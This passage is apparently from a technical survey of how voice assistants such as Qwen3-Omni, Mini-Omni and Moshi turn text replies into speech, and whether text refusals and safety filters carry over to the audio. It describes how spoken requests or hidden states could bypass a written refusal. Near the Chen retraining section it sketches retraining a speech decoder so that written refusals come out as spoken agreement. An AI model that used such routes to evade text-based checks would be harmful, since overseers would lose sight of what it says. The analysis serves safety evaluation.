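The ablations measure average fidelity and expressiveness on ordinary requests. They can't show whether the extra information in hidden states ever changes the meaning of a reply. If the 199 replies in LLaMA-Omni 2's test had 50 words each, they would total about 10,000 words, and a decoder that turned one "can't" into "can" would raise the WER by only 0.01 percentage points. Hidden states could lower the average error rate while causing a few serious errors of this kind.

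Question answering comes closer to measuring meaning. On Llama Questions, a set of spoken factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Omni 2 answered correctly in 70.3% of its written replies but only 60.7% of its speech transcripts. About one in seven correct answers was lost between the written reply and the transcript. Some of the loss may come from the speech recognizer misspelling names, since GPT-4o also dropped from 84% to 74.67% in Wu and colleagues' test on the same benchmark.

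These figures don't show where the wrong words came from. The decoder could have mispronounced the right word, or it could have picked up the text model's second choice from the hidden state. Comparing the misspoken words with the text model's second choices would help to distinguish these causes, especially if the same comparison were made for a decoder that reads only text.

### The case for and against freezing

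A frozen text model can't lose its refusal training, and it responds to typed requests as it did before if the developers leave out the new speech components. Training the speech decoder can't change what the model writes either. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 voice models, and Freeze-Omni had the highest safety score, 79.8 out of 100. GPT-4o-Audio scored 74.5, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-Omni 2 scored 43.7, and the first LLaMA-Omni scored 16.0.

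Wang, Ren and colleagues attribute Freeze-Omni's score to explicit alignment training, but its developers describe no safety training of their own. The score more likely comes from the text model, which they left unchanged.

The comparison is weak evidence for freezing, because the models build on different text models. The largest LLaMA-Omni 2 scored 73.6, and the 3-billion-parameter version scored 59.8, well above the 7-billion one. The safety score is also the product of written content quality, speech quality, and the match between text and speech, so an unnatural voice can lower it even if every refusal is sound.

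A text model with frozen weights can still reply differently to spoken requests than to written ones. Freeze-Omni's text model answered 63.93% of questions from the quiz set TriviaQA correctly when it read them as text, but when the questions were spoken, Freeze-Omni's written answers were correct 53.88% of the time. On another set, Web Questions, the difference was 0.4 points. The speech encoder, the adapter and the prompt embedding change what the text model receives, and its content training never covered such input. The model might therefore comply with a spoken request that it would refuse as text. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by training the prompt embedding on answers that the text model had written.

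Even if freezing Freeze-Omni's text model preserves every written refusal, it protects only the text, because the speech decoder still takes the hidden states behind that text as input. Freezing also constrains developers who find a fault in what the model says, because correcting it in the weights means retraining the text model. They may then have to readjust the speech decoder as well.

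## Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni: hidden states of the text removed

Freeze-Omni's comparison suggested that hidden states help a voice follow its text, but Alibaba's Qwen models no longer pass most of them to the Talker. In Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) and Qwen3.5-Omni (April 2026), the Talker receives the reply as plain text, without the Thinker's hidden states for that text. It therefore no longer has information about which other words the Thinker nearly produced. It still receives features computed from the user's speech and images, so a spoken request reaches it even when the written reply is a refusal.

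### What the Talker still reads

Qwen Team lists three inputs for Qwen3-Omni's Talker: the text of the conversation so far, the current reply as the Thinker generates it, and features of any audio, images or video.

vLLM (2026), a project that develops a widely used program for serving language models, describes more exactly what its implementation of the released model passes from the Thinker to the Talker. The first transfer contains embeddings and hidden states for the prompt. Each later transfer contains only the embedding of the newest token in the reply. *vLLM-Omni* (2026), an earlier and less exact account, describes the Talker as receiving hidden states at every step, which matches neither this description nor Qwen Team's.

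vLLM does not specify which of the prompt's hidden states the Talker uses, but a retraining experiment gives a good indication. Chen (2026), in *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, trained the Talker on typed requests to read a sentence aloud. For this, Chen could leave out all of the Thinker's layers, because the Talker needed only token embeddings. When Chen added spoken requests, the Thinker had to compute hidden states for them first. So the Talker apparently reads embeddings where the prompt is text and hidden states where it is audio, and probably treats images like audio.

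Qwen2.5-Omni's speech followed $p(s \mid t, h(x,t))$. Write $x_{\text{text}}$ for the typed part of the conversation and $m(x)$ for the hidden states at its audio and visual positions. The speech of Qwen3-Omni then follows

$$p(s \mid t,\; x_{\text{text}},\; m(x))$$

The last term no longer depends on $t$. The user's speech comes before the reply, and a hidden state depends only on the input up to that point, so $m(x)$ cannot contain anything the Thinker computes while writing. The Talker also no longer receives the state the Thinker uses to pick its first word, because that state belongs to the text marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the Thinker writes "Sorry", the Talker receives the same input whether the word had a probability of 0.7 or 0.99.

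However, the speech is still not independent of the request, even in a typed conversation, because the Talker can read the user's words.

### Do tokens and embeddings carry the same information?

One of the Qwen Team's reasons for the change is that tokens and embeddings are "effectively information-equivalent" for text. This is true of token embeddings, because a program looks each one up from its token.

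The hidden states that the Talker no longer receives reflect the request and the rest of the context as well as the token itself, so replacing one with the token's embedding discards information.

A weaker version of the claim holds for a whole typed conversation. The Thinker computes its hidden states only from the tokens, so a Talker that reads every token could in principle work them out. In practice, it would have to repeat the Thinker's computation with a much smaller network. The Thinker has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, while the Talker has 3 billion and uses about 0.3 billion. The Talker also lacks the Thinker's weights, which help determine whether the Thinker nearly wrote "Sure".

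This difference matters more for safety than the strict equivalence does. The Talker can read a typed request for a nerve agent recipe, but it has no access to anything the Thinker computed about the answer while writing the refusal. To speak a recipe, the Talker would have to generate one from its own weights.

The Qwen results show no loss of accuracy after the hidden states were removed, although Freeze-Omni made fewer errors with hidden states than without. In figures that Qwen Team published with Qwen3.8-Omni, the larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni had word error rates on SEED of 0.99% in Chinese, 1.26% in English and 6.37% on the hard sentences, compared with 1.42%, 2.33% and 6.54% for Qwen2.5-Omni. These figures show that a Talker can read text accurately without the hidden states, but they don't isolate the effect of removing them, because the codec, the training data and the size of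 the models also changed.

### Filtering the text before the voice speaks it

Qwen Team also points out that other programs can now intervene between the Thinker and the Talker. For example, a safety filter can replace a sentence and pass the new version to the Talker to speak.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, if a filter changed "Sure" to "Sorry" but left the hidden states alone, the Talker would receive the word "Sorry" with a state computed for "Sure". To avoid this, developers would have to run the Thinker again over the new words. In Qwen3-Omni, they only have to look up the new words' embeddings. The strongest safety argument for a text interface is that the Talker receives only the version of the reply that the filter approved.

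Filtering delays speech, though. With one user, Qwen3-Omni's Thinker generates about 75 tokens a second, and the Talker can start speaking about 0.23 seconds after a spoken question. A filter that waits for a full 15-token sentence would add 0.2 seconds, nearly doubling the delay. Waiting for a full 150-token reply would add two seconds. Checking one sentence at a time is faster, but it could miss instructions that look harmless until the last step.

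Developers also have to replace the original reply with the filtered one in the conversation history. Otherwise the Talker could read the original as earlier text on the next turn. Changing the reply doesn't alter $m(x)$, because the Thinker computes it before generating the reply.

### What a spoken request can still carry past a refusal

The second reason for the new design is that text leaves out information the Talker needs for some speech. Qwen Team's example is speech translation that preserves the original speaker's rhythm and timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognizable). To do this, the Talker needs features of the speaker's audio.

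The Talker receives the same kind of features when the user asks for something dangerous. Qwen3-Omni's audio encoder produces 12.5 vectors a second, so a five-second request takes up about 63 positions in the prompt. These vectors carry words as well as tone, because 90% of the encoder's training data is for speech recognition. The Thinker processes them further, and the Talker receives the resulting hidden states along with the written refusal.

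Those states can also reflect text. If the user asks a second question aloud, the hidden states at that question reflect everything before it, including the Thinker's system prompt and first reply. Some of the Thinker's computation over that reply can therefore reach the Talker one turn late. Qwen Team gives the two modules separate system prompts, one for the style of the answer and one for the style of the voice, but traces of the Thinker's prompt could still reach the Talker through the hidden states of the user's speech.

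In principle, the Talker could use this route to copy the user's voice, repeat words from the request or even answer the request. Copying the voice is the most plausible, since translation rewards the Talker for doing so, and it could misapply that skill by speaking a refusal in the user's voice. Answering the request is the least plausible, for the same reasons as in Qwen2.5-Omni.

Chen observed that the audio route affected the voice, but only in a Talker that Chen had retrained to read typed sentences aloud in two new voices, a Chinese speaker's and an English speaker's. The English voice stayed stable when users typed their questions. When they asked in spoken English, the answers sounded like the Chinese speaker, and their similarity to the English voice's answers to typed questions fell from 0.995 to 0.81 (1 is a perfect match). The released model kept its voice when given the same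 spoken questions.

Chen attributes the drift to training with only one speaker per language. Training on two women and two men per language, with enough steps for each, removed the drift even though all the prompts were still typed. Adding spoken prompts but keeping one speaker per language made the English voice drift on typed questions too. Chen measured who seemed to be speaking but not whether the words matched the text. The experiment therefore shows that the audio route can alter the sound of a retrained Talker, but not that a request can change what the released Talker says.

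### How Qwen Team trained the two Thinkers and Talkers

The table lists the stages that follow pretraining for the Thinker and all the stages for the Talker.

| Module | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | Light instruction fine-tuning | Distillation from specialist models |
| Thinker | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | Distillation from replies to typed questions |
| Thinker | GSPO with rule-based and model-judged rewards | Reinforcement learning on long conversations |
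| Talker | Hundreds of millions of speech samples | Over 20 million hours of speech |
| Talker | Cleaner data and longer contexts | Cleaner data and longer contexts |
| Talker | DPO on multilingual speech pairs | DPO on human annotations, and GSPO with rule-based rewards |
| Talker | Speaker fine-tuning | Speaker fine-tuning |

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Qwen3-Omni's Thinker first learns from answers written by larger models. It then writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each next token toward the larger model's. This second step is called on-policy distillation. If the larger model would begin a reply with "Sorry" 99% of the time and the Thinker only 70%, training raises the Thinker's probability. This can pass on a tendency to refuse without any preference pairs. Qwen Team doesn't mention any dangerous requests in the training prompts, but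 the Thinker learned to refuse at some point in training, since its written replies score 99.3 out of 100 on a set of harmful spoken requests.

GSPO, short for Group Sequence Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Its advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

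$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four answers to a math problem is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. To keep each step small, GSPO tracks how far the model has moved on each answer:

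$$s_i = \left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the whole answer under the current model, $q_i$ is its probability under the version of the model that wrote it, and $L_i$ is its length in tokens. The exponent puts long and short answers on the same scale. For a 20-token answer that has become 1.5 times as likely, $s_i$ is about 1.02. Once $s_i$ passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favors, the answer stops contributing to the update.

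Fixed rules set the reward for Qwen3-Omni's Thinker on tasks such as math, code and following instructions. On tasks without a clear right answer, another Qwen model scores the response, using a reference answer where one exists. It could give a harmful answer a lower score, but Qwen Team describes no safety criterion.

Qwen Team found that Qwen3.5-Omni answered typed questions better than spoken ones. In the second stage for the Thinker, the developers therefore trained the model to answer each spoken question with the reply it had given to the typed version. The stated aim is quality, but the method should also carry over refusals, because a refusal of a typed request becomes the target reply for the spoken one. This would make the model less likely to comply with a spoken request it would refuse as text, provided that the training questions include such requests. The third stage rewards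 the Thinker for keeping to one language, a stable persona and the user's instructions over many turns.

Qwen Team trained Qwen3-Omni's Talker with DPO to make multilingual speech more reliable and the system more stable. For Qwen3.5-Omni, they built the preference pairs from human annotations and added GSPO with rule-based rewards. They do not give the annotators' criteria. The annotators most likely judged the sound, since the rest of the pipeline concerns natural, expressive and stable speech, but they could have rejected a clip for offensive words.

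Qwen Team doesn't mention rejecting clips for harmful content or removing such content from the data when it describes how it trained the two Talkers. GSPO can't by itself train a Talker to avoid harmful content. If the reward counts mispronounced words and the Talker pronounces a forbidden sentence perfectly in every recording in a group, all the advantages are zero and the Talker learns nothing from that group.

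### ARIA: keeping speech from running ahead of the text

Qwen3-Omni's Talker takes in text and speech on two parallel tracks, as Qwen2.5-Omni's did. The number of speech tokens per text token varies between languages and between words. A number such as "$1,250,000" takes much longer to say than an ordinary word of the same length. The Qwen Team blames this mismatch for skipped words and misread numbers.

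Qwen3.5-Omni replaces the two tracks with a single sequence in which text tokens and speech tokens alternate. A method called ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment) sets the order. Suppose a passage has $N$ text tokens and $M$ speech tokens in total. At any point in the sequence, after $n$ text tokens and $m$ speech tokens, ARIA requires

$$\frac{m}{n} \le \frac{M}{N}$$

For a passage with 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, the ratio on the right is 4, so after three text tokens the sequence can contain at most 12 speech tokens. At any point, the fraction of the speech produced cannot exceed the fraction of the text read.

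The limit works in only one direction, so any amount of text may come first. This can help when the next word shows whether a number like "1998" should be read as a year or a quantity. Other methods use a fixed pattern or a separate program that finds when each word occurs in the recording. ARIA needs neither, and it adapts to languages that use many text tokens per word. During a live conversation, $M$ isn't available in advance, so the model presumably learns the right pace from training examples arranged this way.

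ARIA makes it easier for the Talker to track its position in the text, which should reduce accidental divergence, such as a dropped "not". But ARIA's rule restricts only the order of the tokens, so a sequence with the wrong words can still satisfy it. ARIA also does not remove the features of the user's audio. Qwen Team kept ARIA in Qwen3.8-Omni.

### A system prompt for the voice

Qwen3.5-Omni's Talker has its own system prompt, which specifies the voice through a written description, audio tokens from a recording, or both. The model can imitate a new voice from a short recording provided by the user, without further training.

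This gives the Talker another input that the Thinker's content training doesn't cover. A description could specify a sneering tone, and a sample of a real person's voice could turn a harmless sentence into an impersonation. A filter on the reply's text would miss both, because the words are acceptable. Developers would have to check the description and the sample, or the finished audio.

### JoyAI-Talker: writing the tone down

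*JoyAI-Talker* (2026) describes a voice model from the Chinese retailer JD.com that handles tone without passing the Talker any hidden states from the Thinker. The Thinker estimates the user's age, gender and emotional state from the audio and reasons about how to respond. It then writes the reply, optionally with a plain-language instruction on how to say it, such as softly and slowly. It can also insert any of ten special tokens for sounds such as a laugh, sigh or cough.

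The Talker reads the instruction, the reply and a vector that identifies the assistant's fixed voice. It doesn't read the user's audio or the conversation. If $i$ is the written instruction, then

$$p(s \mid x, t, i) = p(s \mid t, i)$$

The request can therefore influence the speech only through text that a person or a filter can read. If the Thinker outputs an instruction to use a mocking tone, the person or filter can catch it before the Talker produces any audio.

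The text can't convey the exact movement of the user's pitch or a slight hesitation. *JoyAI-Talker* lists this as a limitation, along with a slightly longer delay. A model like this would struggle to translate a sentence while keeping the original speaker's voice. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a general assistant, which rarely needs to copy the user.

Because the instruction is readable, developers could also train tone with content preferences by pairing a kind instruction with a cruel one. JD.com instead applied DPO to the Thinker's written replies, using judges that assessed correctness, clarity and whether the reply followed the user's instructions. It trained the Talker only with supervised fine-tuning, on data that included expressive film and television performances converted into the assistant's voice. The Talker also determines the style when the Thinker writes no instruction,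 so some decisions about tone don't appear in the text.

### Retraining the Talker alone

Qwen Team released the weights of Qwen3-Omni's Thinker and Talker, but not the encoder that turned recordings into audio tokens for the Talker's training. Without matching tokens, outsiders could not properly teach the Talker a new voice. In November 2026, Chen found that the encoder of Mimi, a public codec from the French laboratory Kyutai, behaves like the missing one when using the first 16 of its 32 codebooks.

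Chen first compared the tables of embeddings inside Qwen3-Omni with Mimi's codebooks. Each table could be predicted from the matching Mimi codebook but from no other, and a different codec with the same architecture predicted nothing. But a modified encoder could also have passed this test, so Chen encoded the same recordings in many slightly different ways and measured which tokens the Talker assigned the highest probability. To check that the test could tell the versions apart, Chen trained 13 small models on tokens of known origin. The pattern of the Talker's probabilities matched that of a model trained on tokens that Kyutai's own software produced at reduced numerical precision. The test can't rule out that the missing encoder's weights differ from Mimi's. The numerical precision made no difference when Chen retrained the Talker to copy a voice.

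Outsiders can now change the voice with little effort. Chen froze the Thinker and trained 6.3 million added parameters in the Talker and the small module that completes its audio tokens. Two and a half minutes of speech per speaker were enough to reproduce a voice, and the training fits on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Chen warns that people could use the tools to imitate someone without their consent.

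The experiments also had two side effects that could not be detected from the written replies. The preset voices Chelsie and Aiden began to sound like the new voices, because all the voices share the same weights. When Chen prepared the training tokens with a popular library at its default settings, about half of the generated sentences ended in a short burst of noise. The library had encoded the last 80 milliseconds of most recordings incorrectly, and the Talker learned to reproduce the error. Word error rates were no worse than with correct tokens, so Chen could not have detected the noise by counting wrong words alone. Adding silence to the end of each recording before encoding it solved the problem.

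The same procedure could do more serious damage if someone trained the Talker on recordings that contradict their text, for instance by pairing written refusals with spoken agreement. Chen did not try this, and it might take far more data than copying a voice. But the frozen Thinker would offer no protection, because it would still produce the same written refusals and pass the same tests of its text. Anyone who adopts a retrained Talker therefore needs to test the audio again, with both spoken and typed requests. Qwen Team offers Qwen3.5-Omni only as an online service and has not released its weights, so people outside Alibaba cannot yet retrain its Talker or check what the Talker receives.

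## Mini-Omni: text and audio from one hidden state

Zhifei Xie and Changqiao Wu released Mini-Omni in 2024. Its single language model, with about half a billion parameters, produces both the written reply and the audio tokens, so there is no separate Talker. A few months earlier, *PSLM* (2024) had introduced a model that also generated text and speech in parallel. In Mini-Omni, one hidden state determines both outputs at each step, so training on the text also changes the speech. Refusal training could carry over to the speech this way, but a loss on text tokens doesn't specify how the speech should change.

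### Eight tokens at each step

Mini-Omni's codec, SNAC, encodes each frame of sound in seven layers, and the model outputs one token for each layer along with a text token. *Mini-Omni2* (Xie and Wu, 2024) describes a successor that keeps this method. Xie and Wu added 7 × 4,160 audio entries to the text vocabulary, for a total of 181,120 entries. One output matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every entry. The code uses the first 152,000 scores to pick the text token and each following block of 4,160 to pick the token for one audio layer.

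The first audio layer starts one step after the text, and each later layer starts one step after the previous one. The table shows how the model would produce "Sorry, I cannot help with that."

| Step | Text | Audio layer 1 | Audio layer 2 | Audio layer 3 | Audio layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | , | frame 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | I | frame 2 | frame 1 | – | – |
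| 4 | cannot | frame 3 | frame 2 | frame 1 | – |
| 8 | . | frame 7 | frame 6 | frame 5 | frame 1 |

The first audio frame is complete at step 8, by which time the model has written the whole sentence. In longer replies, the text gets further and further ahead of the audio, as in Qwen2.5-Omni's dual-track Talker, and padding fills the text slot once the text ends.

At the next step, the model looks up an embedding for each of the eight tokens and averages the embeddings. Only one of the eight comes from the text token, so the model has to learn to give that token enough influence over the sound.

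Results from a much larger model show why text should come before audio. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (StepFun's Step-Audio Team, 2025) describes a 130-billion-parameter network that alternates between text and audio tokens in a single stream. When the network produced only audio, GPT-4o scored its answers at 0.05 for relevance and 0.03 for factuality. When it produced ten text tokens before every 15 audio tokens, the scores were 0.65 and 0.67. The network evidently generated its answers in text and relied on that text to produce the audio.

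### Two copies with one text

Mini-Omni reasons better when it generates only text. Xie and Wu therefore run two copies of the model in parallel on the same request. One copy generates only text, and the other generates both text and speech. At each step, the code discards the second copy's text token and replaces it with the first copy's. Xie and Wu report that this greatly improves reasoning in spoken replies with little extra computation.

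Both copies have the same weights. In the released code, their inputs differ at first only in a marker that requests an audio answer. After that, the audio copy reads the audio tokens it has produced, and the text copy reads padding in their place. If $x$ is the request, $t_k$ the text token at step $k$ and $a_k$ the audio tokens, then

$$t_k \leftarrow W_{\text{text}}\,h^{\text{txt}}_k(x,\,t_{<k})$$

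$$a_k \leftarrow W_{\text{audio}}\,h^{\text{aud}}_k(x,\,t_{<k},\,a_{<k})$$

The arrows stand for picking the highest-scoring entry, which is the released setting. $W_{\text{text}}$ and $W_{\text{audio}}$ are the text and audio parts of the output matrix.

The written reply doesn't depend on the audio tokens, so an error in the audio cannot affect what the model writes next. If a single copy of the model generated both text and audio, and the audio had "I can" where the text had "I cannot", the incorrect audio tokens would be part of its input when it generated the next word of text.

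The speech, however, depends on the request as well as the text, because $x$ appears in the second line. The audio copy also produces its own ranking of possible words, $W_{\text{text}}\,h^{\text{aud}}_k$, which the code does not use. Suppose the text copy outputs "Sorry" where the audio copy would have output "Sure". The audio copy receives "Sorry" as input before it produces any sound, but its internal record of the previous step, when "Sure" ranked higher, remains available for the rest of the reply.

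The audio copy will probably say "Sorry" anyway because, like Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker, it learned from speech that matches the text. The risk should again be highest for words to which the model assigns very low probability.

The batch method would also suit a safety filter, which could put its own wording into the text slot. The audio copy would compute its next hidden state from the new word, so the word and the state would not conflict, as they would in Qwen2.5-Omni. But the audio copy would still have the full request in its context.

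Unlike a small separate Talker, it would also have the knowledge to answer that request, because the same weights produce both its text and its speech. Mini-Omni itself is too weak for this to matter much. Xie and colleagues describe it as speaking without reasoning, and in their comparison it consistently failed to give correct answers. A stronger model with the same design would not have that limitation.

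### Training stages and the match between text and speech

Mini-Omni's training has three stages. The adapters in the table are small networks that connect the language model to speech.

| Stage | What the model learns | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Speech recognition and speech synthesis | Adapters |
| Adaptation | Text answers to spoken and written questions | Language model |
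| Fine-tuning | Text and audio answers | All |

The code includes an optional adapter of six extra layers for the audio output, but the released model runs without it. Text and audio therefore share every layer up to the output matrix.

Mini-Omni2 follows a similar training sequence and adds images. It produces no audio until the third stage, after it has learned to answer questions in text. That stage also includes the earlier text tasks, which should limit how much the model forgets.

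Speech training can make the text output of a model of this kind worse. In *SLAM-Omni*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) built another parallel model on Qwen2-0.5B, the language model behind Mini-Omni2. They found that training it first on speech recognition or synthesis made it worse at following instructions and retaining general knowledge, so they dropped that step and trained the model in a single stage.

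Xie and Wu trained Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2 to imitate examples at every stage and used no preference training. Mini-Omni2 doesn't inherit any either, because it starts from the base version of Qwen2-0.5B, which Alibaba had not yet trained to act as an assistant. Any refusals it learned probably came from example answers. Xie and Wu had GPT-4o write more than 400,000 training entries for voice assistants, and some of these may decline a request.

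They also didn't measure how well the speech matches the text. Their tests cover speech recognition, image captioning, response speed and sample conversations. Chen, Ma and colleagues later measured the match and found a word error rate (WER) of 6.05% for Mini-Omni, 10.24% for Mini-Omni2 and 4.54% for their own model.

SLAM-Omni also predicts text and audio from one hidden state, so this design can't fully explain Mini-Omni's higher error rate. The codec may matter more. SLAM-Omni uses a single layer of tokens that mainly encode the words, and a separate network determines the speaker's voice. This also benefits safety because training the language model on text cannot change that network.

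### How a text loss changes the audio

With a separate Talker, a loss on text tokens has zero gradient for every weight that produces speech. In Mini-Omni, the gradient is zero only for $W_{\text{audio}}$. The loss still changes the layers that compute the hidden state, so the audio scores change too.

Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the text loss for the shared weights, and $g_A$ the gradient of a loss that measures how well the model predicts the right audio tokens. After one small training step on the text alone, with step size $\eta$, the audio loss changes by approximately

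$$\Delta L_{\text{audio}} \approx -\eta\, g_T \cdot g_A = -\eta\,\lVert g_T\rVert\,\lVert g_A\rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, the cosine is positive and the audio improves without any training of its own. If they point in opposite directions, the audio gets worse. At a right angle, the step has almost no effect on the audio loss.

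*WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this angle in models that produce text and speech with shared weights. Its cosine was close to zero on average but varied widely between training steps. Under preference training, the text gradients were much larger than the speech gradients, so the text largely determined how the shared weights changed.

The audio can change even if the average effect is near zero. If each step raised or lowered the audio loss by 0.0006 at random, the loss would typically change by about 0.06 in one direction or the other after 10,000 steps, because random steps only partly cancel. The formula also leaves out the curvature of the loss. When a model already predicts audio well, a large move in an arbitrary direction is more likely to make its predictions worse than better.

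Shared weights could help the text and audio copies agree on content. Training that makes the text copy more likely to write "Sorry" probably makes the audio copy favor "Sorry" too. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o's refusals mostly carried over from text to audio. But if the developers train only on written conversations, the training inputs contain no audio tokens. The audio copy takes in audio tokens at almost every step, so its hidden states could change less than the text copy's, or differently.

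Developers can keep Mini-Omni's delayed schedule without sharing the weights. *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that has a separate Talker and uses a similar schedule for eight audio layers. Its training loss is the text loss plus a weighted audio loss. Xie's later model, *Mini-Omni3*, takes in audio but outputs only text, so any speech has to come from another system.

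### Preference training with shared weights

Xie and Wu did no preference training, so the evidence has to come from other models. Chen, Ji and colleagues used VITA-Audio, in which one network alternates between producing text and speech tokens. They compared DPO on the text tokens alone with DPO on all tokens. They also tested a hybrid that combined reinforcement learning on the text tokens with supervised training on the text and speech of example replies.

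VStyle tests expressive speech, with Gemini-2.5-Pro judging the audio. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and its score here reflects how often the written reply refuses.

| Version of VITA-Audio | VStyle: acoustic control | VStyle: empathy | VStyle: average | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.55 | 94.1 |
| DPO on text tokens | 2.03 | 4.38 | 2.56 | 71.3 |
| DPO on all tokens | 1.49 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 65.0 |
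| Hybrid | 2.55 | 4.44 | 2.91 | 97.1 |

DPO on the text tokens left the VStyle average almost unchanged, but empathy improved while control over features such as pace and volume got worse. The DPO objective specified neither change. The gain in empathy may come from kinder wording, because the judge evaluates the words along with the voice. The decline in acoustic control is harder to explain by wording and is more likely a side effect of the shared weights, although a difference of 0.23 in one comparison is modest evidence.

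The fall in refusals is larger, and it occurred in the text itself. To build each preference pair, the researchers generated eight spoken replies and picked the best and worst using a score that weighted content and sound equally. A reply could therefore be preferred partly for its voice, and DPO would then make its words more likely. Only 74 of the 13,510 training examples came from the two datasets named for safety. A developer teaching refusals would instead use preferences based on content. The result shows that a preference loss on text can weaken refusals when few of the pairs concern them.

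DPO on all tokens did much more damage to the voice. One reason is that automatic judges are poor at ranking speech. On VITA-Audio's replies, Gemini-2.5-Pro's rankings correlated with human rankings at 0.50 for content but only 0.15 for sound. DPO on all tokens also lowered Kimi-Audio's VStyle average from 2.56 to 1.70 and its AdvBench score from 100 to 88.5. Kimi-Audio's parallel design is closer to Mini-Omni's, but Chen, Ji and colleagues did not test DPO on text tokens alone with that model.

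The Step-Audio Team had a similar problem. DPO on all tokens caused some mismatches between text and audio, so they removed the audio tokens from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{k \in \text{text}(y_w)}\log\frac{p_{w,k}}{q_{w,k}} - \beta\sum_{k \in \text{text}(y_l)}\log\frac{p_{l,k}}{q_{l,k}}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{w,k}$ and $q_{w,k}$ are the probabilities that the model and the reference assign to token $k$ of the better reply, and the sums include only text tokens. The loss therefore has no direct term for the audio predictions, but training on it still changes weights that those predictions depend on.

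They then took a weighted average of the parameters of three models. Two models from successive stages of supervised training each had a weight of 5/11, and the DPO model had a weight of 1/11. DPO had started from the first supervised model, so the final model keeps only one eleventh of the change DPO made to the parameters. This should reduce side effects on the voice, but it weakens the intended change to the text just as much.

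The hybrid instead trains the speech tokens on recorded replies through imitation, which always accounts for at least 20% of the loss. The preference part changes only the probabilities of text tokens. On both models, the hybrid had the highest VStyle average of the methods tested, and Kimi-Audio's AdvBench score stayed at 99.5. Developers who add refusal training to a model like Mini-Omni could do the same by including recordings of the refusals, so that the training covers speech as well as text.

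## Moshi: a text stream inside the audio model

Moshi, which Kyutai released in 2024, is a voice model that listens and speaks at the same time (Défossez, Mazaré et al., 2024). Like Mini-Omni, it uses one large network for both text and speech, but a second, smaller network reads each text token before producing the sound. Researchers have since trained Moshi on preferences about what it says and when it speaks, and their work provides direct evidence on whether a loss applied only to text changes the spoken reply.

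### One frame at a time

Moshi divides a conversation into frames of 80 milliseconds and has no fixed turns. In every frame it outputs one text token and eight audio tokens, one for each codebook of the Mimi codec. The first codebook mostly encodes the words, and the other seven encode finer detail and lag one frame behind. Moshi also takes in eight audio tokens per frame from the user's audio. While it listens, its own audio tokens decode to near silence.

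The large network, called the Temporal Transformer, has 7 billion parameters and began as Helium, a text model that Kyutai built for the purpose. It reads everything from earlier frames. Write $W_s$ for the text token in frame $s$, $A_s$ for Moshi's eight audio tokens and $U_s$ for the user's. The network's hidden state is then

$$z_s = \text{Temporal}(W_{<s},\, A_{<s},\, U_{<s})$$

An output layer turns $z_s$ into probabilities for the text token. The smaller network, the Depth Transformer, then generates the eight audio tokens one after another:

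$$p(W_s, A_s \mid \text{past}) = p(W_s \mid z_s)\,\prod_{q=1}^{8} p(A_{s,q} \mid z_s,\, W_s,\, A_{s,<q})$$

The audio depends on the text token $W_s$ and also on $z_s$, which reflects everything the user has said up to the previous frame, so the user's request can affect the audio even when the text is fixed. Moshi samples $W_s$ from $z_s$, so the Depth Transformer, like Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker, also receives the ranking of the words that the model didn't choose.

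Moshi's speech also influences its later text, because $A_{<s}$ is part of the input to $z_s$. Moshi does not transcribe the user's speech, so a filter on its text stream would receive Moshi's replies without the user's questions.

### Padding and delay

Défossez and colleagues call the text stream an inner monologue. A word usually takes more frames to say than it has tokens, so Moshi fills the remaining frames with a padding token. Just before the next word, it outputs another special token to mark the end of the padding. This separates the decision about when to start the next word from the choice of which word to say.

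About 65% of the text tokens in English conversation are padding, or roughly eight frames per second. In those frames $W_s$ doesn't identify a word. The Depth Transformer reads no tokens from earlier frames, so its only information about which word is being spoken comes from $z_s$. Qwen Team could remove the reply's hidden states from the Talker's input because the Talker keeps its own record of the text, but Moshi's Depth Transformer couldn't finish a word without $z_s$.

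Padding also controls when Moshi speaks. The text stream contains only padding while Moshi is silent, and forcing the end-of-padding token makes it start talking immediately. A loss on the text stream can therefore train both the timing and the content of Moshi's speech.

The delay between the text and audio streams determines which one controls the content. Défossez and colleagues trained a version with the audio two seconds behind the text, which works as a text-to-speech system with a word error rate (WER) of 4.7% on recordings of read books. With the text two seconds behind the audio, the same design works as a speech recognizer with a WER of 5.7%.

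In conversation, there is no delay between Moshi's text and audio streams, so each text token comes before the audio only within its own frame. This leaves little time for a safety filter to check the text. Moshi generates text at the speed of speech, three or four tokens a second, so a filter that waited for a 15-token sentence would delay the audio by four or five seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in Qwen3-Omni.

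### What the monologue adds

Défossez and colleagues tested Moshi on spoken questions with and without the text stream. The last row gives Helium's scores on written versions of the same questions.

| Model | Web Questions | Llama Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi without text stream | 9.2% | 21.0% | 7.3% |
| Moshi | 26.6% | 62.3% | 22.8% |
| Helium, text only | 32.3% | 75.0% | 56.4% |

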